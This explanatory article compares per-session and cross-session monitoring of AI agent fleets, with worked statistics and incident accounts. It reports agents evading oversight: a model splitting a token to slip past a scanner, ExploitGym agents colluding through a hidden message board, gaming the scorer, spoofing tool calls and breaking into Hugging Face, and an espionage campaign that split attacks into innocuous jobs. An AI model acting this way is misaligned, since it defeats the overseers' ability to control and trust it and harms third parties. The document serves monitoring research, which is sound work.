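# Behavioural baselines across sessions for fleets of AI agents

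## Agents, sessions and the idea of a behavioural baseline

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how a person, machine or program normally acts. Security teams have compared new activity with these baselines since the 1980s, mainly to detect stolen accounts and dishonest employees. By 2026 several security vendors wanted to do the same for AI agents by recording what they usually do across tasks and investigating when their behaviour changes. An organisation can instead judge each task separately and keep no record afterwards. This costs less and stores far less information about other people, so a lasting record is justified only if it reveals harm that the simpler method misses.

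An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

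A company that sells furniture online might run 500 copies of a customer-support agent. Each copy reads a ticket, looks up the customer in a database and sends an email. The copies, which together form the company's fleet, share one model, one set of written instructions and one set of tools. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from the first instruction until the software discards the agent's working context, which is the text the model receives as input. Here, each ticket is one session. A trace is the ordered record of a session's messages, tool calls, results and times.

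The furniture company is the deployer, because it puts the agents to work, and the firm that serves the underlying model is the provider. The deployer has its own database logs and knows which employee set up which agent. The provider handles traffic from many deployers, but all it knows about the furniture company's database is what passes through the model.

### Describing normal and measuring distance from it

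Anomaly detection involves describing normal behaviour, measuring how far a new observation lies from it, and setting a threshold beyond which someone reviews the observation. As an invented example, suppose that support sessions over the past month looked up an average of 4 customer records each, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual measure of distance is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the new value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. A session with 10 look-ups has z = (10 − 4) / 1.5 = 4, so a detector with a threshold of 3 flags it. A lower threshold catches smaller departures but also flags more harmless sessions, and no threshold eliminates both missed anomalies and false alarms.

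*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that an agent's baseline include at least these measures: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools used, the computing cost per task, how concentrated payments are among recipients and, where it applies, the hours of operation. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person from a security company submitted to the body that writes internet standards, and it has no official standing.

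Sharif's worked example is an online-shop agent that sends 95% of its payments through one payment service, in amounts around $40, while producing about 8 events a minute. An attacker's text then makes it attempt $5,000 payments through a different service to a recipient it has never paid, 15 times in 30 seconds. The payment service, the recipient, the event rate and the mix of events all depart from the baseline, and the combined score triggers an alert. Nobody ran this example, and it is a somewhat easy test, since a flat limit on payment size would have stopped the same attack without a baseline.

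An anomaly is a departure from usual behaviour, so the method cannot, as Sharif concedes, detect an agent whose behaviour is harmful but always stays within its baseline. Distance from the baseline also doesn't reveal motive. A session with 10 look-ups may be theft, or it may be an agent helping a customer with a complicated family account.

### From audit trails to behaviour analytics

The idea predates Denning, who is usually associated with it. The consulting firm James P. Anderson Co. studied a client whose computers already logged usage, largely for billing. Its report, *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), is based on the premise that such logs can yield "normal" ranges for each user. The firm chose the job or session as its unit because each has a definite beginning and end, and it proposed recording the time of day, the duration, and the programs and files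 used.

The firm also ranked inside users by how hard they are to catch. A masquerader works under somebody else's identity, and his activity adds to the real owner's, so it should show up as extra use at odd times or in odd volumes. A legitimate user who abuses his own access may leave no extra use. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch because he controls the machine well enough to stop it recording him. The firm thought a satisfactory statistical method of noticing small abuses, such as an authorised user extracting two more records than he should, was "probably not feasible".

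Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model turned this into a general design, independent of any particular computer or type of attack, and many later systems followed it. The system keeps a historical profile of each user, matches every new audit record to the right profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile as needed. It also has a set of rules for known kinds of abuse. Jackson, Stallings and colleagues describe an early system of this kind, built by Los Alamos National Laboratory. It summarised activity in weekly profiles of single users and of the laboratory's whole network, compared the profiles with rules written by experts, and passed suspicious cases to human auditors.

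The commercial version came much later. Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, published a guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014, according to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*. A year later it changed the name to "user and entity behavior analytics" (UEBA) to include machines such as servers, routers and connected devices, as IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* explains. UEBA is the direct model for what vendors now propose for agents.

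The method had a settled form by 2018. That year's edition of Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) describes products that profile users, hosts, applications, network traffic and data stores, and compare each with its own past behaviour and with its peers. Many of the products give every user or machine a continually updated risk score, typically from 0 to 100, so that analysts can start with the highest scores instead of working alert by alert.

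The guide is less positive than the sales material of the time. Buyers found that deployment took more time and labour than vendors promised. A trial needed at least 30 days, partly so the software could build its baselines. Profiling works poorly for system administrators and developers because their behaviour is so irregular. If a user or a whole peer group is already behaving badly when profiling begins, that behaviour will look normal from then on. All of these difficulties also apply to agents, some more severely.

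### How agents differ from employees

Agents don't keep office hours as employees do. An executive of Exabeam, which sells behaviour analytics, argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in a person but means nothing by itself in an agent. More generally, James P. Anderson Co. had pointed out in 1980 that if normal time can be any hour of any day, no detector can find use outside normal time. For the furniture company, time of day is still somewhat informative because customers send fewer tickets at night, but look-ups per ticket are a better measure than look-ups per hour.

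Agents also act in bursts. One workflow can touch dozens of services within seconds, as the same article points out, so a threshold set for people would flag nearly everything. Sharif says agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users. He gives no source for the figure, and it surely varies with the job.

A support session may last only a few minutes, whereas Gartner's analysts allowed 30 days for learning a baseline. A single session is too short to establish a pattern, so the baseline has to be attached to something that persists, such as the agent's role, its login credential, its instructions or the model version. There is no agreement yet on which to use. The question hardly comes up with employees, because the same person returns from one day to the next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,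 2026), a draft from the US standards institute's cybersecurity centre, seeks public comment on whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or ephemeral, perhaps lasting for a single task.

Agents can change between two tickets, much faster than people do. Each ticket is a new prompt that affects the agent's behaviour differently. One edit to the shared instructions alters all 500 copies, and a new model version from the provider may alter them without any edit. Permissions also tend to grow, as when a company first lets an agent read orders and later lets it issue refunds. Sharif's answer is to log every code change, software update and model change as a separate event, so that a sudden shift in behaviour without a preceding event stands out. This helps with changes the deployer knows about, but it does not show whether the behaviour after a known update is acceptable.

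The last difference partly makes up for the others. No employer has 500 nearly identical employees. If each of the furniture company's 500 copies handles 60 tickets a day, the company collects 30,000 comparable sessions daily, and a baseline that would take a month to build for one person can take a day or two. The copies also form a natural peer group, which is a set of agents with the same role, tools and model version that can be compared with one another. If copy 212 starts emailing addresses outside the customer list and the other 499 do not, the comparison is about as clear as monitoring can provide. But a bad instruction or a flawed model affects all the copies together, so the fault can be found only by comparing them with past behaviour, not with one another.

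How well a behavioural baseline works will depend on the agent's job. A support agent with three tools and fixed instructions is probably easier to describe than most employees. A general-purpose coding agent, which does something different for every user, looks more like the developers Gartner's analysts warned about. Much of the writing on baselines for agents comes from companies that sell them, and it contains arguments and invented cases rather than measurements.

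### Three questions for a monitor

"Monitoring" covers at least three questions that need different information.

The simplest check is whether a rule forbids an action. If the rules say that the support agent may email only the customer who opened the ticket, software can check each email before it leaves, without any history of the agent's behaviour. However, a rule covers only what somebody thought to forbid. Simon Hunt, product chief at Securonix, another vendor of behaviour analytics, says that access controls establish whether an agent may open a document store, but are much less useful for judging whether opening it makes sense in context.

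A per-session monitor is a detector that judges a session from its own trace and keeps nothing afterwards. For example, it can catch a session in which a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent reads 300 customer records. Every look-up is within the agent's permissions, but the session as a whole does not fit the request. The monitor may be a second AI model that reads the trace with a general idea of what answering a parcel query involves. It does not need data from earlier sessions, but it cannot detect anything that becomes visible only when several sessions are compared.

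A behavioural baseline helps show whether an agent, or a whole fleet, is behaving differently from before. Suppose that after an update every copy looks up one more customer record than it needs, raising the average from 4 to 5 per session. If the standard deviation is 1.5 records, the change is about 0.7 standard deviations for a single session, and no sensible threshold would flag it. This is roughly the two surplus records that James P. Anderson Co. gave up on detecting. But over a day of 30,000 sessions, the fleet reads 30,000 records it doesn't need, and the daily average varies far less than the count for a single session. If sessions were independent of one another, the standard error of that average would be 1.5 / √30,000, or about 0.009, and the shift of 1 would be about 115 times as large.

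Real sessions are not independent. A product recall can change what thousands of customers ask about on the same morning, so the true noise in the daily average is much larger than that formula gives, and a harmless cause can shift the average substantially. Pooling still helps, but it requires a cross-session monitor, a detector that keeps information from earlier or parallel sessions and uses it to judge new ones.

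### Misuse by a person and misbehaviour by an agent

Suppose the monitor reports that one copy of the support agent read 3,000 customer records overnight. A dishonest employee may have told it to, or a thief with that employee's password. In both cases a person misuses the agent, which does as it is told. Or perhaps nobody asked for the records, and the agent collected them because something in its training or instructions led it to treat more data as better service. That is misbehaviour by the agent, because neither the deployer nor the user wanted it. Hunt's example is the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test reportedly chained together security flaws and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing the objective it had been given.

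Some cases, such as indirect prompt injection, fall in between. In this attack, an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a ticket. An outsider intends the harm, but the agent also departs from what its deployer and user want. NIST groups this with other adversarial attacks. It has separate categories for models with a planted backdoor and for uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives, meaning goals other than the intended ones. It asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which it treats as another subject.

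The jump to 3,000 records looks the same whatever caused it, so one baseline can serve both purposes, but an alarm alone will not show which problem the company has. James P. Anderson Co. likewise expected that it would be hard, at least at first, to tell a masquerader from a legitimate user who was misusing the system. Hunt adds configuration drift and a legitimate change in how people use the agent as two innocent or partly innocent explanations.

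Misuse and misbehaviour need different remedies, however. The company can respond to misuse by closing an account or confronting a person, but misbehaviour requires it to withdraw a model version or rewrite the instructions, perhaps for all 500 copies. The company also needs to group sessions in two ways to have a baseline for both problems. Someone who misuses agents can spread the work over many copies, so the pattern appears only if the company groups sessions by person or account. A fault in the model is spread across all customers and appears when the company groups sessions by model version and instructions.

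## What monitoring within one session detects and misses

A company can monitor each session as it runs, even if it doesn't group sessions by person or model version. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes such a monitor by which part of the trace it reads, at which points it runs, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The monitor flags the session the first time the score reaches a threshold. Reading less makes a monitor faster and cheaper, but limits the kinds of harm it can detect.

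### Classifiers, rules and trace readers

The narrowest monitors check one message at a time. An input classifier checks what goes into the model, and an output classifier checks what comes out. Many are "guard models" such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are language models trained to label a message "safe" or "unsafe" under a written policy. At the furniture company, an input classifier would block a customer's message asking the support agent how to build a weapon. It would let through a request for the last ten orders sent to Mill Lane, because the wording is harmless no matter who sends it.

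Before executing a tool call, the software checks the tool and its arguments against a list of rules. Besides the rule on email recipients, the furniture company might require an employee's approval for refunds above $200 and forbid any agent to delete the orders table. These checks are quick and predictable, and they happen before the call can do any damage. But the software checks each call separately, so a capable agent may find a series of calls that causes harm even though each one passes.

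OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a secret string that gives a program access. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the string never appeared in one piece. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The scanner could not make use of these statements, but anyone reading the whole trace would have found them.

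After each message from the agent, a trace reader, usually a second language model, receives the trace so far with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and average several scores to reduce noise. Rereading a growing trace after every step takes much more compute than classifying single messages. Pramod and colleagues also cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they see less. In one of their designs, one model picks out quotations from the trace and another scores only those.

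One study tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocuous requests within one conversation. In others, a tool result contains an indirect prompt injection. The main measure is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors that scored the agent's actions reached 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that scored the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections.

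These figures count a flag anywhere in the trace as a detection, even if it comes after the harm. In one transcript the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted work that still looked harmless, and a flag at message 71 would have come too late to recover the data. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, every monitor did poorly on divided tasks.

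The test was also easier than real use in some ways. A language model wrote many of the agents' messages and simulated many of the tools. The researchers measured how many attacks each monitor caught at a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags) of up to 10%. At the furniture company, which has 30,000 sessions a day, a 10% rate would mean 3,000 false alarms daily.

### Google Cloud's and OpenAI's monitors

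Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses the logs and traces that agents leave in the customer's storage. Fast statistical detectors screen the sessions for outliers. A slower stage evaluates the flagged sessions and produces a written explanation of each verdict, and a third stage examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service looks for misused tools, abused privileges, agents that abandon their assigned role, faults that spread through a workflow, and runaway use of computing power. Because it runs alongside the agents, it doesn't slow them down, but it also can't hold back an action until the analysis is finished.

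This service reports on sessions, but its screening stage must compare traffic with some baseline, because Google Cloud says it identifies outliers and trends to thin out "baseline traffic". Google Cloud does not specify which sessions form that baseline, how far back they go, or whether a weak signal in one session affects the judgement of the next, so customers shouldn't assume that the service adds up weak signals across sessions. By contrast, Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, the documentation of a tool for managing agents, says that the tool sets normal ranges for each agent from the last 30 days of activity. Google Cloud also sells separate detectors that search audit logs for signs such as excessive permission denials, according to its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. Denials can accumulate over many sessions that each contain only one or two.

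OpenAI built its monitor after it paused internal access to the long-running model. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

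OpenAI published no detection rate, and a replayed model does not always repeat its misbehaviour. The severity ratings also look a little low. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, without a good reason, it logged in to its owner's other machines and tried to log in to some belonging to colleagues.

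OpenAI does not describe its monitor as keeping any memory between sessions. That memory matters less for a model that works for days or weeks in one session, because a single trace can contain all the failed attempts and workarounds. The same monitor would have much less to examine in each session at the furniture company, where the agent's context disappears after every ticket. Whether per-session monitoring is enough therefore depends partly on session length, which the deployer chooses for reasons other than monitoring.

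Some checks cover even less than one session. Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for customers with this arrangement evaluate each interaction individually. OpenAI was testing an extension that examines related interactions together, on the grounds that some serious risks become visible only across them.

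### Fifty sessions with a weak signal

An invented example shows how much a monitor can miss if it keeps no record of earlier sessions. The monitor gives each session a suspicion score, and harmless sessions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody divides a harmful task over 50 sessions that each look only slightly odd, averaging 0.8 with the same standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.72 flags one harmless session in 10,000, or about three a day at the furniture company.

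Take the sessions singly first. A session from the divided task reaches the threshold only if chance adds at least 3.72 − 0.8 = 2.92 to its score, which has a probability of about 0.00176. The probability that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00176)^50 ≈ 0.084,

so the monitor misses the whole task about 92% of the time.

Now add the 50 scores together. For harmless sessions the sum averages 0, and its standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.07 rather than 50, because the random highs and lows partly cancel. The threshold that flags one harmless sum in 10,000 is therefore 3.72 × 7.07 ≈ 26.3. The sum for the divided task averages 50 × 0.8 = 40, and it exceeds 26.3 about 97% of the time. In general the signal grows in proportion to the number of sessions n, and the noise only in proportion to √n. A small group of sessions gains much less from this:

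| Sessions in the task | Caught by testing each singly | Caught by testing the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 61% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 97% |
| 100 | 16% | over 99.9% |

The comparison slightly favours the single tests, because fifty of them have about a 0.5% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a harmless group of sessions, while the test of the sum has a 0.01% chance.

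This result is fragile because it assumes, among other things, that the scores are independent. Suppose any two sessions of the same user have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because some people always write unusual requests. The standard deviation of the sum then rises from 7.1 to about 17.2. If the company keeps the old threshold, about 6% of harmless users trigger an alarm. If it raises the threshold to restore the rate of one in 10,000, it catches the divided task only about 8% of the time and loses nearly all the benefit of adding scores. Comparing each user with their own past removes the part of the correlation that comes from stable habits, which is a good reason to use a baseline rather than a plain running total.

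The calculation also assumes that the company knows which 50 sessions belong together. If they are scattered among 450 harmless sessions on the same account and the monitor adds up all 500, it catches the task less than 3% of the time, which is worse than testing each session singly. If the attacker uses ten accounts with five sessions each, testing each account's sum catches at least one account about 24% of the time. With 50 unconnected accounts, the rate falls back to 8%. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a service can stop a divided task if it can group all the requests. When attackers used identities that the service could not link, all ten policies tested in the paper either failed or blocked too many harmless requests.

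Finally, adding up scores works only if every session of the task is somewhat odd in a way the monitor measures. A careful attacker could make each session ordinary by that measure. The shift would then be 0 instead of 0.8, and adding up scores would not help detect the task without a better measure.

Experiments also show a gain, though a smaller one than in the calculation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied attackers who use a weak model without safeguards to split a forbidden question into innocuous ones, put these to a stronger model, and have the weak model assemble the answers. On 50 multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best version of this attack got about 51% right, though some of those answers were guesses.

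An off-the-shelf guard model that classified the divided requests one by one had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks (prompts written to overcome a model's refusals). Training it on examples of both attacks raised the AUC to 0.76 for divided requests and 0.89 for jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues also kept a list of each user's most suspicious prompts across sessions and had a model assess the list as a whole. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained guard model. Attackers could increase false alarms by mixing in many harmless queries, and the method relied on tracing every query to one user.

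The guard model's 0.60 and the 0.95 that Pramod and colleagues reported for divided tasks come from different data and different models, so they are not cleanly comparable. Still, the better result came when the monitor could read the pieces of the task together in one trace. Improving a classifier that reads single messages does not give it access to the other messages.

### Patterns that no single trace contains

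In a *divided task*, every part is acceptable and only the total does harm. A dishonest employee who wants 3,000 customers' addresses can have the support agent look up four per ticket over 750 tickets. Four is the average number of look-ups in the earlier example, so the usual measure gives each session a score of 0. The evidence is in the number of tickets he opens, or in how few of those customers had contacted the company. Missing context can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a way to detect divided tasks in traffic that cannot be traced to an account, cites a benchmark in which checks without history also flagged too many complex but legitimate requests.

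*Repeated probing* is different because the monitor may judge every session correctly and still fail to stop the attacker. An attacker rewords a forbidden request, starts a new session each time, and stops when one version gets through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A single refusal looks like a safeguard working, and people sometimes make forbidden requests out of curiosity or by accident. Three hundred refusals on one account in an afternoon suggest an attack, but a monitor that keeps no record between sessions can't detect that pattern.

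*Coordination between accounts* removes even that clue. Forty customers might each send the furniture company a photograph of a broken table leg and ask for a refund. The agent may be right to pay each claim on the evidence it has, but comparing the sessions would show that all forty photographs are of the same table. Each account made only one claim, so grouping sessions by account doesn't help. The company has to look for similar material across accounts that have no stated connection. OpenAI lists both coordination and repeated probing among the risks that call for a view across interactions.

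*Slow drift* often has no attacker. Suppose the support agent granted refunds for 10% of complaints in January and 16% in June, with no change in the products or the refund policy. An employee who reads any one of the June refunds may find it defensible, because the policy leaves room for judgement. The trace of one session can't show the increase, because a refund rate is calculated over many sessions. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) formally treats a similar problem, in which a monitor collects traces from several runs of the same program. After each run, the monitor rejects the program if the accumulated traces are enough to do so, and otherwise waits for another run.

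A *stolen credential used plausibly* may be the hardest of these to notice. A thief with an employee's password asks the support agent for things the employee might plausibly request, in modest amounts and during working hours. The login is valid, the requests fit the role, and the agent behaves correctly. Detecting the theft requires comparing the session with the real owner's activity. The thief may ask about a different region's customers, make requests in an unfamiliar style, or be logged in from one city while the owner is logged in from another. The account's total activity may also rise, but the increase may be too small to detect if the thief takes very little.

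A longer history reveals these patterns only if somebody links the right sessions and chooses measures that the patterns change. It is also easier to think of plausible attacks than to show that they are common, and this list is not evidence of how often any of them occurs.

### When monitoring one session is enough

Per-session monitoring works well when the harmful act is visible in the trace. Snowflake, a data-platform company, reports that its detector caught an agent that had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace, which is recognisable as a problem without any history from earlier sessions. Pooling scores across sessions can hide such an act. In the earlier 50-session example, suppose instead that 49 sessions are harmless and score 0 on average, while one contains a blatant act and scores 6 on average. Testing each session separately catches the act about 99% of the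 time, but testing the sum catches it only about 0.2% of the time because the other 49 sessions add noise. A company that replaced its per-session monitor with a pooled score would therefore become worse at detecting obvious misconduct.

The same applies to tasks that an attacker splits up within one conversation, although the monitors in the Oxford benchmark often flagged these at the wrong moment. Detecting a risk that a single trace reveals does not require the deployer to keep the trace after the check.

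Permissions can make detection less important. If the support agent has no tool for exporting the customer database, an attacker who plans an export over 50 sessions still can't carry it out. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, which introduces a test set for cross-session detectors, Azarafrooz (2026) accepts that access controls, missing resources and the model's own refusals stop some attacks before they cause damage, but argues that these layers are not sufficient because a capable attacker can divide a task to get around them.

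The strength of that objection depends on the harm. Permissions work best against acts that no legitimate session requires, such as deleting the orders table. They work badly against the employee who collects 3,000 addresses four at a time, because a support agent needs to be able to look up four addresses to do its job. The company could limit each employee to 100 look-ups a day, which would slow him down considerably. But that limit requires a counter that persists across sessions, so it is already a small cross-session monitor, although it stores a number instead of 750 conversations.

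A history of earlier sessions can also be useless when damage happens quickly. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a table or send a large payment with one call, before there is a second session to compare. Only a check that runs before the action, such as a rule, an approval step or a trace reader that can pause the session, can prevent this. A detector that reads the logs afterwards can help the company limit the consequences, however many sessions it examines. Earlier sessions help only if they contained preparations that someone could have noticed, such as test payments to the same recipient. A newly deployed agent has no earlier sessions, so on its first day the company has to rely on rules, permissions and what it can find in each trace.

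## Recorded cases of harm spread over sessions, accounts or agents

Invented examples can show what a cross-session monitor might catch, but not whether real harm takes that form. Two incidents have enough published detail to check this. Anthropic found an espionage campaign in September 2025, and OpenAI's own agents carried out an intrusion during a test in July 2026.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

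Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's operators chose the targets, and the agents looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, they worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

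The group had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked progress and combined the results of many sessions. Anthropic says each job looked legitimate on its own. The group also posed as employees of security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

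Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection of the campaign. It does not name the detector or say how long the group had been active before that. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them, which suggests that the group had several accounts and that Anthropic had not previously connected them.

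The word "sustained" suggests some kind of count. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, at several per second. No person works that fast, but a company's large fleet of coding agents might, so the rate alone is weak evidence. The type of work is stronger evidence. The agents relied mostly on standard security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and they took in far more data than they wrote. Keeping a count of each account's use of such tools for a few days would not have required a statistical baseline or stored conversations.

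Linking sessions by target would have been more precise. A genuine security firm may run the same tools all day, but it has its clients' permission and is unlikely to be attacking some 30 unrelated organisations, including government agencies, in several countries. A session that deals with only one target does not show this range of targets.

Azarafrooz cites the campaign as an attack that guardrails confined to one session are "structurally unable to see", because its steps were malicious only in combination. Anthropic's account only partly supports this. The separate jobs looked legitimate, but some of the longer sequences did not. In one lasting two to six hours, Claude logged in to a company's database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value. If one session contained much of that sequence, a trace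 reader could have flagged it. The main obstacle would have been the cover story, since hired testers do similar things. Anthropic doesn't say how the group divided this work among sessions, so outsiders can't tell whether any session contained enough of it to be flagged.

Azarafrooz also overstates the evidence by treating the campaign as proof that an attacker can defeat permissions and refusals "by decomposition alone". Anthropic describes the false identity as the key to Claude's cooperation, and it could confirm only a few successes among the 30 or so targets. An Anthropic rule requiring proof of permission before Claude could attack outside systems might also have helped.

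### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sealed environments without direct internet access and intended them to have no contact with one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it applies to customer traffic.

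Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and one of the few services they could reach was a shared store of software packages. On 8 July an agent began leaving messages there as folder names. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in.

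METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board up to 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all work assignments. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the secret data.

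On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

These figures are approximate. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught several errors in that analysis and expects others remain.

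The two companies discovered the intrusion separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sifts security logs, and reports that correlating several signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face was therefore combining weak signals, but from its own machines, since it had no access to the agents' traces. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

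Azarafrooz objects that detectors working from logs raise the alarm only after an attack has succeeded. That was true here. The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face still cut them off on 13 July.

OpenAI took longer to detect the intrusion. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving access rights in OpenAI's own research systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then the intrusion had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had announced it four days earlier.

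Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

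On 4 July the store went down under the agents' traffic. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had therefore received a warning about this test two weeks before the break-in, and another detector would have helped only if somebody had acted on its alerts.

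### Signals available before the break-in

OpenAI's network rule limited the agents to fetching software through approved internal services, but flaws in the package store let them relay requests through it to other sites. A second, independent filter allowing the store to contact only a fixed list of package suppliers would probably have blocked the route to Hugging Face, without needing any record of the agents' earlier behaviour. OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat begins with this kind of restriction, enforced in several layers.

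OpenAI also believes monitoring individual runs would have worked. It says its current monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

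But OpenAI made these claims about sessions it already knew were bad, and it published no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal in a hacking test, because breaking into software is the assigned work. The network scan of 27 June may have seemed less alarming for the same reason.

Another difficulty is that agents tampered with their traces. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or the two organizations were describing different runs.

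A limit on the number of new files and folders would have detected the message board early, without anyone having to understand the messages. Agents needed the store only to install packages, so they had no reason to create large numbers of folders with invented names. By 20 July, the part of the store that served as the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent one another. METR's initial impression was that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. Before the rebuild, though, many agents shared one login, so counting by login would have shown one very busy user without identifying the agents responsible.

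Links between agents were even stronger evidence, because OpenAI had meant them to have no contact. If one agent's message turned up in another's trace, the isolation had failed, however harmless the message was. Once investigators knew where the board was, a plain text search for its location returned 1,196 transcripts. METR estimates that the agents in its full set of about 1,300 were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. OpenAI could not have run that search in June, because the agents had not yet created this board. But its responders had found an earlier board, and they might have learned from a similar search how many sessions were involved before they decided to let the run continue.

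Some sessions can be understood only alongside others. METR describes agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. In a summary of results, such a session looks like an ordinary failure. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a secret signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents did not have to repeat the original theft, so a full account of the harm has to include sessions that had ended days before.

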